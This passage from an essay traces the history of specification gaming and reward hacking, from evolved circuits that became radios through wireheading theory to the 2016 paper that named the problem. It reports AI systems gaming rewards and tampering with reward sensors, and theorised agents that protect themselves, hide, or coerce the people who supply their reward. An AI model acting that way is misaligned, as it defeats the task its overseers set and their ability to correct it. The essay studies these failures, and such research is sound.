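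Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was faint and its frequency was unstable. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The 20 readings covered only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles of a 25 kHz wave, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. Tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. When somebody held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

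In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had become part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Jon Bird and Layzell considered the radio a success. Their paper is about how animals acquire new senses, and one of its examples is the bones of the middle ear, which evolved from parts of the gills and jaw. They argued that the radio was only the second device to build itself a new sensor in a comparable way, after a chemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They also argued that this could hardly happen in a simulation, because a programmer has to list in advance everything that a simulated circuit can sense. A physical circuit can use signals that nobody listed, which also makes a specification hard to write, because people can only forbid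 signals they have thought of.

Retellings have changed some details of the story. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the experiment to a team from Duke University, perhaps because a Duke website hosts a copy of the paper, but Bird worked at Sussex and Layzell at Hewlett-Packard.

### How the stories got into print

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection that contains most of these cases. They thank Elizabeth Ostrowski for a suggestion that led to the idea, made more than ten years earlier in a laboratory at Michigan State University, so the project seems to have begun several years before the 2016 safety paper. The organisers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists and received more than 90. The first version, from March 2018, contained 27, and the final version, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, has 32. The people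 who had run the experiments provided the accounts and became co-authors.

Lehman and colleagues gave several reasons why experienced researchers all knew such stories while the literature hardly mentioned them. An exploit usually got in the way of the question an experiment was meant to answer, so researchers fixed the bug and moved on. Papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. Many scientists also think surprise is too subjective to belong in a paper. The stories therefore survived in talks and conversation, and some disappeared when researchers retired.

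The collection has four categories. The first, misspecified fitness functions, includes Sims's towers, the empty list and Ofria's organisms. The second, unintended debugging, covers flaws in simulators and other software, including Feldt's overflow and Q*bert. The third contains valid solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and the fourth covers results that resemble biology, such as parasites that copied themselves by running their neighbours' code. Only the first two categories are gaming in the present sense.

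Thompson's circuit is in the third category, as a valid solution that nobody had expected, but the 2016 safety paper cites a paper of his alongside the radio in its discussion of reward hacking. Thompson's own account supports calling the circuit a valid solution, because it did exactly the task he had set. The radio is therefore a much better example of gaming. Thompson's circuit was sensitive to temperature, but he acknowledged that he hadn't asked for robustness.

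Whether a result counts as an exploit depends heavily on what the experimenter wanted. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like the empty list, this gait met the literal request, but it counts as a good solution because the team wanted variety.

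To explain the first category, Lehman and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law and the similar Campbell's law. They cite a 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper on British monetary policy and a 1979 article on planned social change by the social scientist Donald Campbell. They also describe the mistake as confusing the map with the territory, a favourite phrase on LessWrong, and cite Alfred Korzybski, who made it famous decades before the forum existed. They don't cite LessWrong for any of these ideas, but that is only moderate evidence that they learned them elsewhere, since scholars often look up the original source for something they first heard from a colleague.

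### What anecdotes can establish

The collection proves that these failures happen across many kinds of task, even to competent people, but we can't estimate their rate from it. The organisers asked for surprising stories and published the best third or so, and nobody knows how many uneventful experiments the contributors had run. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common, and that the most common kind is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This may well be right, but it rests on the experience of people in the field. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey as a next step.

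Layzell's experiment is unusual because the total number of runs is known. At least half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, so at most half produced radios. That limit applies only to one fitness function, to which Layzell had deliberately added a reward for noise.

The accounts are also recollections, some two decades old, by people who had probably told them many times. The organisers describe the collection as fact-checked, and first-hand reports are much better than hearsay. But in several cases, the person telling the story was also the one best placed to check it.

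### Creativity and free debugging

People in this field found the exploits annoying. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next winning arrangement broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

More often, researchers were amused, and some found the exploits useful. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" that shows the creatures' unexpected ways of cheating. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to map underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and it produced maps that scored very well but showed chaotic heaps no geologist would accept. They published the work in 1999 in a paper whose title called evolutionary algorithms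 "fitness function debuggers". They thought the algorithm had revealed what the experts knew but had left out of the score.

Many biologists doubted they could learn anything from evolution in a computer, since a simulation might only return what its programmer had put in. Creatures that evolved in ways their programmers didn't intend were a further reason to celebrate because they were a good answer to that objection. Lehman and colleagues define creativity as producing something both original and effective, and by that definition an exploit can be creative if "effective" means a high score. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, cite the collection both as evidence that genetic algorithms generate novelty and as a warning about the choice of objective.

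Safety researchers who read about the falling towers ask what would happen if the system were powerful and the stakes were real. Most of these experimenters could stop the run and change a line of code, so they lost only an afternoon or perhaps a few weeks. Their practical advice still overlaps with that of safety researchers. Lehman and colleagues recommend looking at the winning solutions as well as their scores, searching for loopholes as an adversary would, and expecting to revise the fitness function several times. They add that careful supervision matters most when safety is at stake.

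Lehman and colleagues used more of the vocabulary of AI safety in the final version of their paper than in the earlier one. In the March 2018 version, they called the first category "selection gone wild" and briefly linked it to the "nascent field" of AI safety, citing the 2016 paper and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the final version, they called the category "misspecified fitness functions" and expanded the passage to list the problems that safety researchers worked on, including reward hacking, which they described as "also known as wire-heading".

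## Wireheading: the theory of agents that take over their own reward

The term "wire-heading" had a narrower meaning before people used it as another name for reward hacking. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain worked as a reward. Rats that could switch on the current by pressing a lever pressed it repeatedly. The science fiction writer Larry Niven drew on such experiments in a 1969 novella, in which a man is found dead in his locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. He has apparently starved while stimulating the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called such addicts "wireheads".

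In AI, wireheading means that an agent takes control of its reward signal or its senses instead of doing the task. The office robot that tips over bins still has to pick up the rubbish, but a wireheading robot would reprogram its counter and ignore the rubbish. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a learner that wireheads.

The candidate program that deleted its answer files came close to wireheading, but probably by accident. The theorists who studied wireheading mostly had no real cases to examine, so they worked with mathematical models of agents far more capable than any that existed.

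### The delusion box

Their usual starting point was AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It weights each program of L bits by 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to ask what an agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

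According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalized a similar idea. They first described a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon discovers that the best policy is to turn in circles, much as the bicycle did. They expected a more intelligent agent to find a shortcut to the reward itself, and modelled all such shortcuts as a "delusion box" between the agent and the world.

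At each step the agent sends an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action with a real observation, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become sufficiently sure that it does.

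They compared four agents, all built like AIXI but with different aims.

| Agent | What it tries to get | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, to write those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
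| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Not consistently, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

For the reinforcement learner, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where r̄ is the reward the agent expects from honest work, and the last term generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

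P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time P, its confidence in the box, reaches 67 percent, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by 91 percent. The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence, because its score halves with each step of delay. If it can fake success in three steps but would need ten to actually succeed, it will use the box by the time P passes 2^(3−10), which is less than 1 percent.

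Ring and Orseau gave a reason to doubt that a wireheading machine would be as harmless as Niven's addict, who starves. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is part of the world, and the world can overwrite it. An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum can lose that reward only if the code that keeps it there is changed. In a simplified case, they argued, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information. They suggested that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

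Ring and Orseau offered "statements" and "arguments" but rarely full proofs, and they covered only special cases of the survival result. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would have little use for the delusion box, but it would also have no particular reason to do useful work, such as cleaning an office.

### Values in place of rewards

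Their paper appeared at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. At the same conference, Daniel Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning what to value* that an agent that maximises a reward signal may end up pursuing something other than what people value, and he proposed a different solution. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes this alternative as an agent comparable to AIXI that is uncertain about its own utility function, the rule that scores how good an outcome is. The agent gives every possible utility function a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns.

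*Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong essay, describes a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that you want the sandwich at work. If it goes straight there, it has a 70 percent chance of doing what you want, but it can improve those odds if it can check your calendar first. An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to find out what people want.

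Dewey's agent may also have a reason to fool itself, because it judges each possible future by the beliefs about value that it would hold in that future. If it can influence those beliefs, it may steer them towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

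In 2014, Dewey proposed the "reward engineering principle": as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. The principle applies to badly chosen rewards as well as hijacked ones, and Krakovna and colleagues made much the same point about specifications in 2020. Dewey's phrase was adopted more widely than his mathematics. Arbital's *Reward engineering* credits him with the term and uses it for research that replaces a hard objective with "a nicer proxy".

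In a 2012 paper in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed an agent that builds a model of the world and applies a fixed utility function to the modelled world instead of to its observations. A chess-playing agent of this kind assigns high utility to winning positions on the modelled board. If it considers rigging its sensors, its model predicts that the pieces will stay where they are, so the plan doesn't increase its utility.

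The agent does need an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### A chess player that can't rewrite the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Hutter accepted that Hibbard's agent would not wirehead. They compared it to someone who declines to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions for life. But somebody still has to write the agent's utility function, and a goal like "make humans happy" is hard to specify. Rewards are much easier to provide, so they designed an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what its utility function should be.

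They first showed that this is not enough by itself. Suppose a chess player can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it has two theories of what its trainers want:

| Theory | Probability | Value of neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want it to win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| They want it to lose | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second theory, so the agent will then be certain that its trainers wanted it to lose, and it will score the outcome as 1. The neutral position scores 0 whatever the agent does to the sensor. The agent therefore prefers to lose and rig the sensor, even though it initially thought the second theory was less likely.

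Everitt and Hutter added a restriction. For each situation it might bring about, the agent predicts what reward its sensor will report and what reward an accurate sensor would report, given its current beliefs about values. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. A rigged sensor is almost certain to report 1, while an accurate one probably wouldn't, so the agent may not rig its sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that the restricted agent judges every action by its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

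In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where a delusion fixed its reward at the maximum. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent with only states without a delusion. Everitt and Hutter called the work a tentative start. Their theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and the designer has to give it beliefs about values that match its predictions whenever the sensor is accurate.

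### Corrupted reward channels

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treated wireheading as one case of a wider problem. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward, but the agent observes only that reward as altered by the state's "corruption function". One example is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower and so observes the maximum reward. Another is the game-playing boat that circles for points, although its sensors work correctly. The model covers both cases because a badly written reward and a hijacked one can each produce a high observed reward where the true reward is low.

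The paper first shows that no agent can solve the problem in full generality. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards across the two average 1/2 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. As a result, any agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the robot example, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

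Everitt and colleagues also consider milder assumptions, under which the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common and that it can stay in any state. The agent can still lose nearly all the available reward, even if it treats observed reward purely as evidence of true reward. With 100 risky states, it can lose 99 percent.

The agent learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken. It can avoid this problem by getting information about a state from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues called decoupled feedback. For example, it could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can check each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. With more than 2q places,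 a majority vote must be right, so three places are enough when one state is corrupt.

Careful human evaluations back in the laboratory meet this condition. Stories might too, because people can tell a story about the shower anywhere. Watching a supervisor act helps less, since each action mostly tells the agent about states a few steps away. The theorem assumes that most states give accurate information, an assumption that fits a faulty sensor better than a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

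When no such information is available, an agent can choose at random among states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the state with the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the milder assumptions above hold, this limits the loss to about 6 percent. Everitt and colleagues partly justified the method by Goodhart's law, since a measure becomes less reliable the harder an agent optimises for it.

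They also wrote that earlier work had mostly been about wireheading, and they credited the 2016 safety paper with arguing that corrupt rewards would be a problem for much less capable systems too. But for the term "reward hacking", they cited page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book. The citation may be for the idea rather than the exact words, though they evidently saw the subject as older than the 2016 paper.

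### A small community

Most of these people knew one another's work well. Mark Ring was at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and Laurent Orseau was at AgroParisTech in Paris. By 2017 Orseau was at DeepMind with Krakovna and Shane Legg, and the three wrote the paper on corrupted rewards with Everitt and Hutter of the Australian National University. Everitt had joined DeepMind by June 2018, when Everitt and Hutter (2018) listed wireheading, delusion boxes and misspecified rewards in a single catalogue of problems. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, as did Dewey by 2014.

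They published largely outside mainstream machine learning, at conferences and workshops on artificial general intelligence and AI ethics, though a short version of the 2017 paper appeared at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The papers also built on one another. Everitt and Hutter took their self-delusion function from Ring and Orseau, and based a key condition in their proof on a principle of Armstrong's. By 2017, the researcher who would compile the specification gaming list had joined this line of work.

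### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Most of this theory concerns agents that choose actions because they expect those actions to bring reward, or evidence of value. AIXI is designed to do this. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that neural-network agents trained by reinforcement learning probably won't do this. Turner had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory and had previously believed the opposite.

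In his account, reward shapes the agent during training. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens whatever led it to put the rubbish away. Later, the robot may work out that the button controls its training. But nothing has trained it to value the button, and if it values putting rubbish away, pressing the button would train it to press the button instead.

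Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward, such as reaching the goal. He added that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. He agreed that AIXI would wirehead forever but thought this irrelevant to real systems. He allowed that a robot that happened to hit the button early in training might learn to keep hitting it, and advised keeping it out of reach until the robot understood what the button did.

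The argument does not affect the examples of the bicycle and the bin-tipping robot, because training strengthens circling if circling is rewarded, whether or not reward itself is the agent's goal.

Michael Cohen took the other side in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. He imagined a box that displays a number as the reward and a camera that reads the number for the agent. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. A rational agent should therefore test which of the two determines its reward, if it can do so with little effort, by making the camera read a different number from the one on the box. If the camera's reading does, the agent can get as much reward as it likes by controlling what the camera reads.

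Cohen and Turner were largely talking about different agents. Cohen's agent already plans for future reward, and Turner doubted that training would produce such an agent. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay was about methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. Even those methods could produce a network that plans internally, and that network might plan for reward.

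In December 2025, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, defended the essay but withdrew one of its arguments. He had thought that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including many stories in which clever AIs pursue it. He now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously from ordinary training. His main evidence was an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude in stages toward tampering with its reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

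That is about one trial in 4,000, which counts against the idea that trained models readily seize their reward. But the experiment measured tampering, and a model could seek reward without tampering. Turner acknowledged that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that a model may just mean "doing well" when it mentions reward in its written reasoning. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, the LessWrong version of his post, doubted that seeking reward and gaming a task were naturally distinct, since a reward function is also a specification.

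Researchers at OpenAI have tried to separate the motives by experiment. They train a model on invented documents in which the program that grades its code rewards one style of writing loops, while the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation requires another. The model can't satisfy both, so the style it chooses is evidence of whether it follows the grader. LessWrong posts in January and March 2026 continued the argument, discussing reward-seeking as a threat and proposing toy scaling laws for when it emerges.

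## The 2016 paper that named reward hacking

The theorists of wireheading wrote about idealised agents, mostly for one another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared on 21 June 2016, brought their problem to ordinary machine learning researchers. It covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from badly designed AI systems. Amodei and colleagues described five problems that they considered ready for experiments, and illustrated them all with the same fictional office-cleaning robot.

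"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, two of which arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. The first is negative side effects, where a robot rewarded only for moving a box may move it but knock over a vase on the way. The second is reward hacking, where the robot collects its reward without doing the job. The other three problems are judging an agent's work when careful judgments are impractical to make often, stopping it from doing something dangerous while it explores, and keeping it reliable when its surroundings differ from those it trained in.

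Only one of the paper's six authors, John Schulman, gave OpenAI as an affiliation, though many accounts credit the paper to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor elsewhere. OpenAI described the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers" in its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016).

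The mistake of crediting the paper to OpenAI began almost at once. In *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Petras (2016) shared an article of 22 June that called the paper "the next OpenAI initiative". Amodei then changed jobs, and he was working with OpenAI by 30 August, when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). In December, OpenAI called the paper "our research paper".

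### Six ways for a reward to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". The wider term also covers an agent that takes a shortcut in the world without tampering with its reward signal or senses, like the bin-tipping robot. Their opening example is closer to wireheading. An agent finds a buffer overflow (a programming error that lets data spill into memory meant for something else) in the code that computes its reward, and uses it to get an extremely high score.

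"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six causes of reward hacking, beginning with partially observed goals. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can only report what it sees, and a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If it sees three messes and then shuts its eyes, a reward that counts visible messes gives it the maximum reward. A reward based on everything the robot has seen and done would not, because three messes that nobody has cleaned up are probably still there. In principle, some reward of this second kind always matches the true objective, but Amodei and colleagues warned that it is often far too complicated to use.

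Complexity is another cause of reward hacking, for the same reason that long programs have more bugs than short ones. If a system has 100 parts, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault an agent could exploit, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of the video game Super Mario World, in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run any code the player likes. People did this using software tools, not AI agents.

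"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses "abstract rewards" to mean rewards that depend on a concept such as "clean". A designer may need a neural network to recognise the concept, but researchers had shown in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. An agent that searches hard for reward may find something the network scores very highly but no person would call clean.

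"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with a hypothetical cleaning robot. Its designer notices that good cleaning ordinarily uses more bleach, and so rewards the robot for the amount it uses. The robot might then pour bleach down the drain to earn more reward.

The paper's example of a feedback loop comes from advertising. Suppose a website shows popular advertisements in larger type. An advertisement that gets a lucky burst of clicks grows larger, which brings more clicks and makes it larger still. The site meant to use clicks to find out which advertisements were useful, but the clicks now mostly reflect the size of the type. Amodei and colleagues regarded this as a special case of Goodhart's law.

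The last cause, environmental embedding, is wireheading proper. Reward has to be computed by physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, though textbooks treat it as simply coming from the environment. An agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that hardware. For example, an agent playing a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. If a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says this form of reward hacking seems particularly hard to prevent.

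The six causes overlap a good deal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two of them as involving Goodhart's law, and a robot that closes its eyes is also wireheading, because it has taken control of its senses. The list works well enough as a checklist for designers, but it doesn't sort cases into separate categories.

### From careless designers to a research problem

People who worked on reward shaping had treated the circling bicycle as a bug to fix. Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem", because it had turned up in so many domains. They also considered the earlier attitude, on which the cases may have little in common and each just shows that a designer chose a bad objective. They answered that causes such as partial observation make the right objective hard for anybody to choose, and that researchers could work on those causes.

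The evidence on reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was thin, consisting of two evolved circuits, some advertising systems, a body of theory and an imaginary robot. The paper said that modern reinforcement learning agents already exploited glitches to win video games, but cited no example. It also conceded that in the simple systems of the day the problem might not arise, or might do little harm before somebody fixed it, since a broken advertising system costs its owner some revenue for a while. Much of the argument was a forecast that hacks would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. The paper added that an agent that has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

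They offered ten possible remedies and pointed out holes in several of them:

- Capping the reward blocks strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. It does nothing about the robot that closes its eyes, which earns only the normal maximum.
- Combining several rewards, for example by always using the lowest, forces the agent to fool all of them. Some behaviours may do exactly that.
- A reward function could be an agent in its own right, searching for situations that the first agent rates highly and a person rates low. It would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks.
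- Designers can train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. They then can't correct it either.
- Designers can leave a loophole open on purpose as a trip wire, and stop the agent if it goes through. A capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested blinding the agent, which meant training it so that it can't work out how its reward arises. Taylor and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted methods that would still work on machine learning systems far more capable than existing ones. They considered any solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended critically on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, as blinding does. Amodei and colleagues, however, were looking for experiments that somebody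 could run that year, and blinding an agent to part of its environment was one.

### Counting the citations

Amodei and colleagues list 170 references, and cite 26 of them in the section on reward hacking.

| Where the work comes from | Works cited | What it is there for |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading and agents that modify themselves | 8 | Earlier theory, environmental embedding, one remedy and the proposed experiments |
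| Neural networks, mostly how to fool them and how to use one against another | 5 | Abstract rewards and three remedies |
| Advertising and learning from logged feedback | 4 | Feedback loops |
| Evolved hardware | 2 | An opening illustration |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) | 2 | Training a reward function in advance |
| Economics | 1 | The statement of Goodhart's law |
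| Other | 4 | Planning with partial information, Super Mario World, containing an AI system, and combining objectives |

Wireheading theory has the largest share, nearly a third, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" relies on it more than that share suggests, since the paper's definition and proposed experiments both start from it. The paper also complains that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, which is a fair description of the wireheading literature but not of evolutionary computation.

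Advertising deserves more attention than histories of the idea usually give it. The four works include a study by Léon Bottou and colleagues of how to use records of past clicks to predict what would have happened if advertisements had been placed differently. In advertising, the designers already had working systems, real users and money at stake, and the proxy was going wrong in ordinary commercial use. Amodei and colleagues cite the study three times in the section, as often as they cite Ring and Orseau.

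*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has 170 references, but it cites neither the 1998 bicycle paper nor the 1999 theorem on shaping. The authors plainly knew the surrounding literature, since they cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning and, elsewhere in the paper, Sutton and Barto's textbook, which contains the warning about the chess program. They nevertheless wrote that problems like this had "received so little study in the past". They may never have connected shaping with safety.

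For Goodhart's law, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites a 1984 printing of Goodhart's paper on British monetary policy. None of the 26 works cited in the reward hacking section is a LessWrong post. The paper does cite one elsewhere, Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* from 2012, as an informal discussion of side effects. So Amodei and his coauthors were willing to cite the forum when they knew an idea had come from there, which makes its absence from the reward hacking section a little more telling.

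### Friends, advisers and essays

The informal writing that inspired the paper included Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), an essay he wrote as a doctoral student. Half of it is about ordinary engineering. Steinhardt complained that machine learning models were opaque and fragile, and gave the example of a program for recognising names that was 92 percent accurate on one set of texts and 58 percent on a similar-looking set.

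The other half is about global catastrophes, including one that Steinhardt called "mis-optimization", in which a very capable AI gains power and harms people by pursuing too narrow a goal. He argued that such a system would acquire knowledge more easily than values. A system that has learned false facts makes bad predictions and can detect them, but it might never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. The bin-tipping robot is an example, since all its beliefs about bins are true.

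Steinhardt credited Bostrom with the problem of AI that pursues narrow goals, cited Yudkowsky on how easily an AI might gain power, and thanked Christiano and two people from MIRI for comments on a draft. But he used neither the phrase "reward hacking" nor Goodhart's law. His essay most resembles the 2016 paper in its complaint about fragility, which matches the paper's problem of changed surroundings.

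Christiano contributed through his blog, *AI Control*. In their section on judging an agent's work, Amodei and colleagues say that one of its essays heavily influenced them. The essay is about an agent that sees its true reward only occasionally and has to learn which more readily available signals predict it. The most specific influence of both essayists is therefore outside the section on reward hacking, although the same authors also wrote that section.

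Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, including wireheading and environmental embedding, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and had done little on modern machine learning. This directly acknowledges that a group close to LessWrong had already worked on one of its six causes of reward hacking. However, the five MIRI papers it cites there are mainly about logic and decision theory, and none of them appears in the section on reward hacking.

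The personal connections went back years. The paper's acknowledgements include Daniel Dewey, who had written the reward engineering principle, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder interested in AI risk. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the six authors as "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its organisational strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that Amodei helped review first-round applications to the institute's research grants programme. A grant from the institute later supported Christiano.

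Several of the authors had thus been talking to people from this community for at least three years and had probably come across its favourite ideas, which is a reason not to read much into a missing citation. But the connection is easy to overstate, because a meeting about MIRI's strategy may not have touched on Goodhart's law, and anyone who works with metrics can pick up the law elsewhere. MIRI welcomed the paper in its newsletter as "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

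### Perverse instantiation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had described almost the same failure two years earlier. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called it "perverse instantiation", in which a superintelligent system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In his examples, if they tell it to make people smile, it paralyses everyone's face into a permanent grin. If they ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains, as Olds and Milner did with the rats.

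Bostrom drew the same contrast between the stated goal and the intended one, but he was writing about a system too powerful to allow a second attempt and intelligent enough to understand what its programmers had meant. The office robot has almost no power and understands nothing about its designers.

Amodei and colleagues cite the book in their introduction, for the risk of "misspecified objective functions in superintelligent agents". They add that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, which can lead to speculation that lacks precision. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) likewise wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The new name probably helped separate the problem from that speculation, because an engineer could work on reward hacking without holding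 any opinion about superintelligence, which was hardly possible with perverse instantiation.

It is uncertain whether the authors coined the new name. They neither cite anyone for it nor claim it as their own, and later writers have disagreed about whom to credit. Everitt and colleagues pointed to Hutter's 2005 book. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, credited Bostrom, citing a publication dated 2017, which is too late to be the origin unless it reprints something older. Most authors cite the 2016 paper, and most researchers seem to have got the phrase from it, even if somebody used it earlier. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to models that cheat, dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to the 2016 paper.

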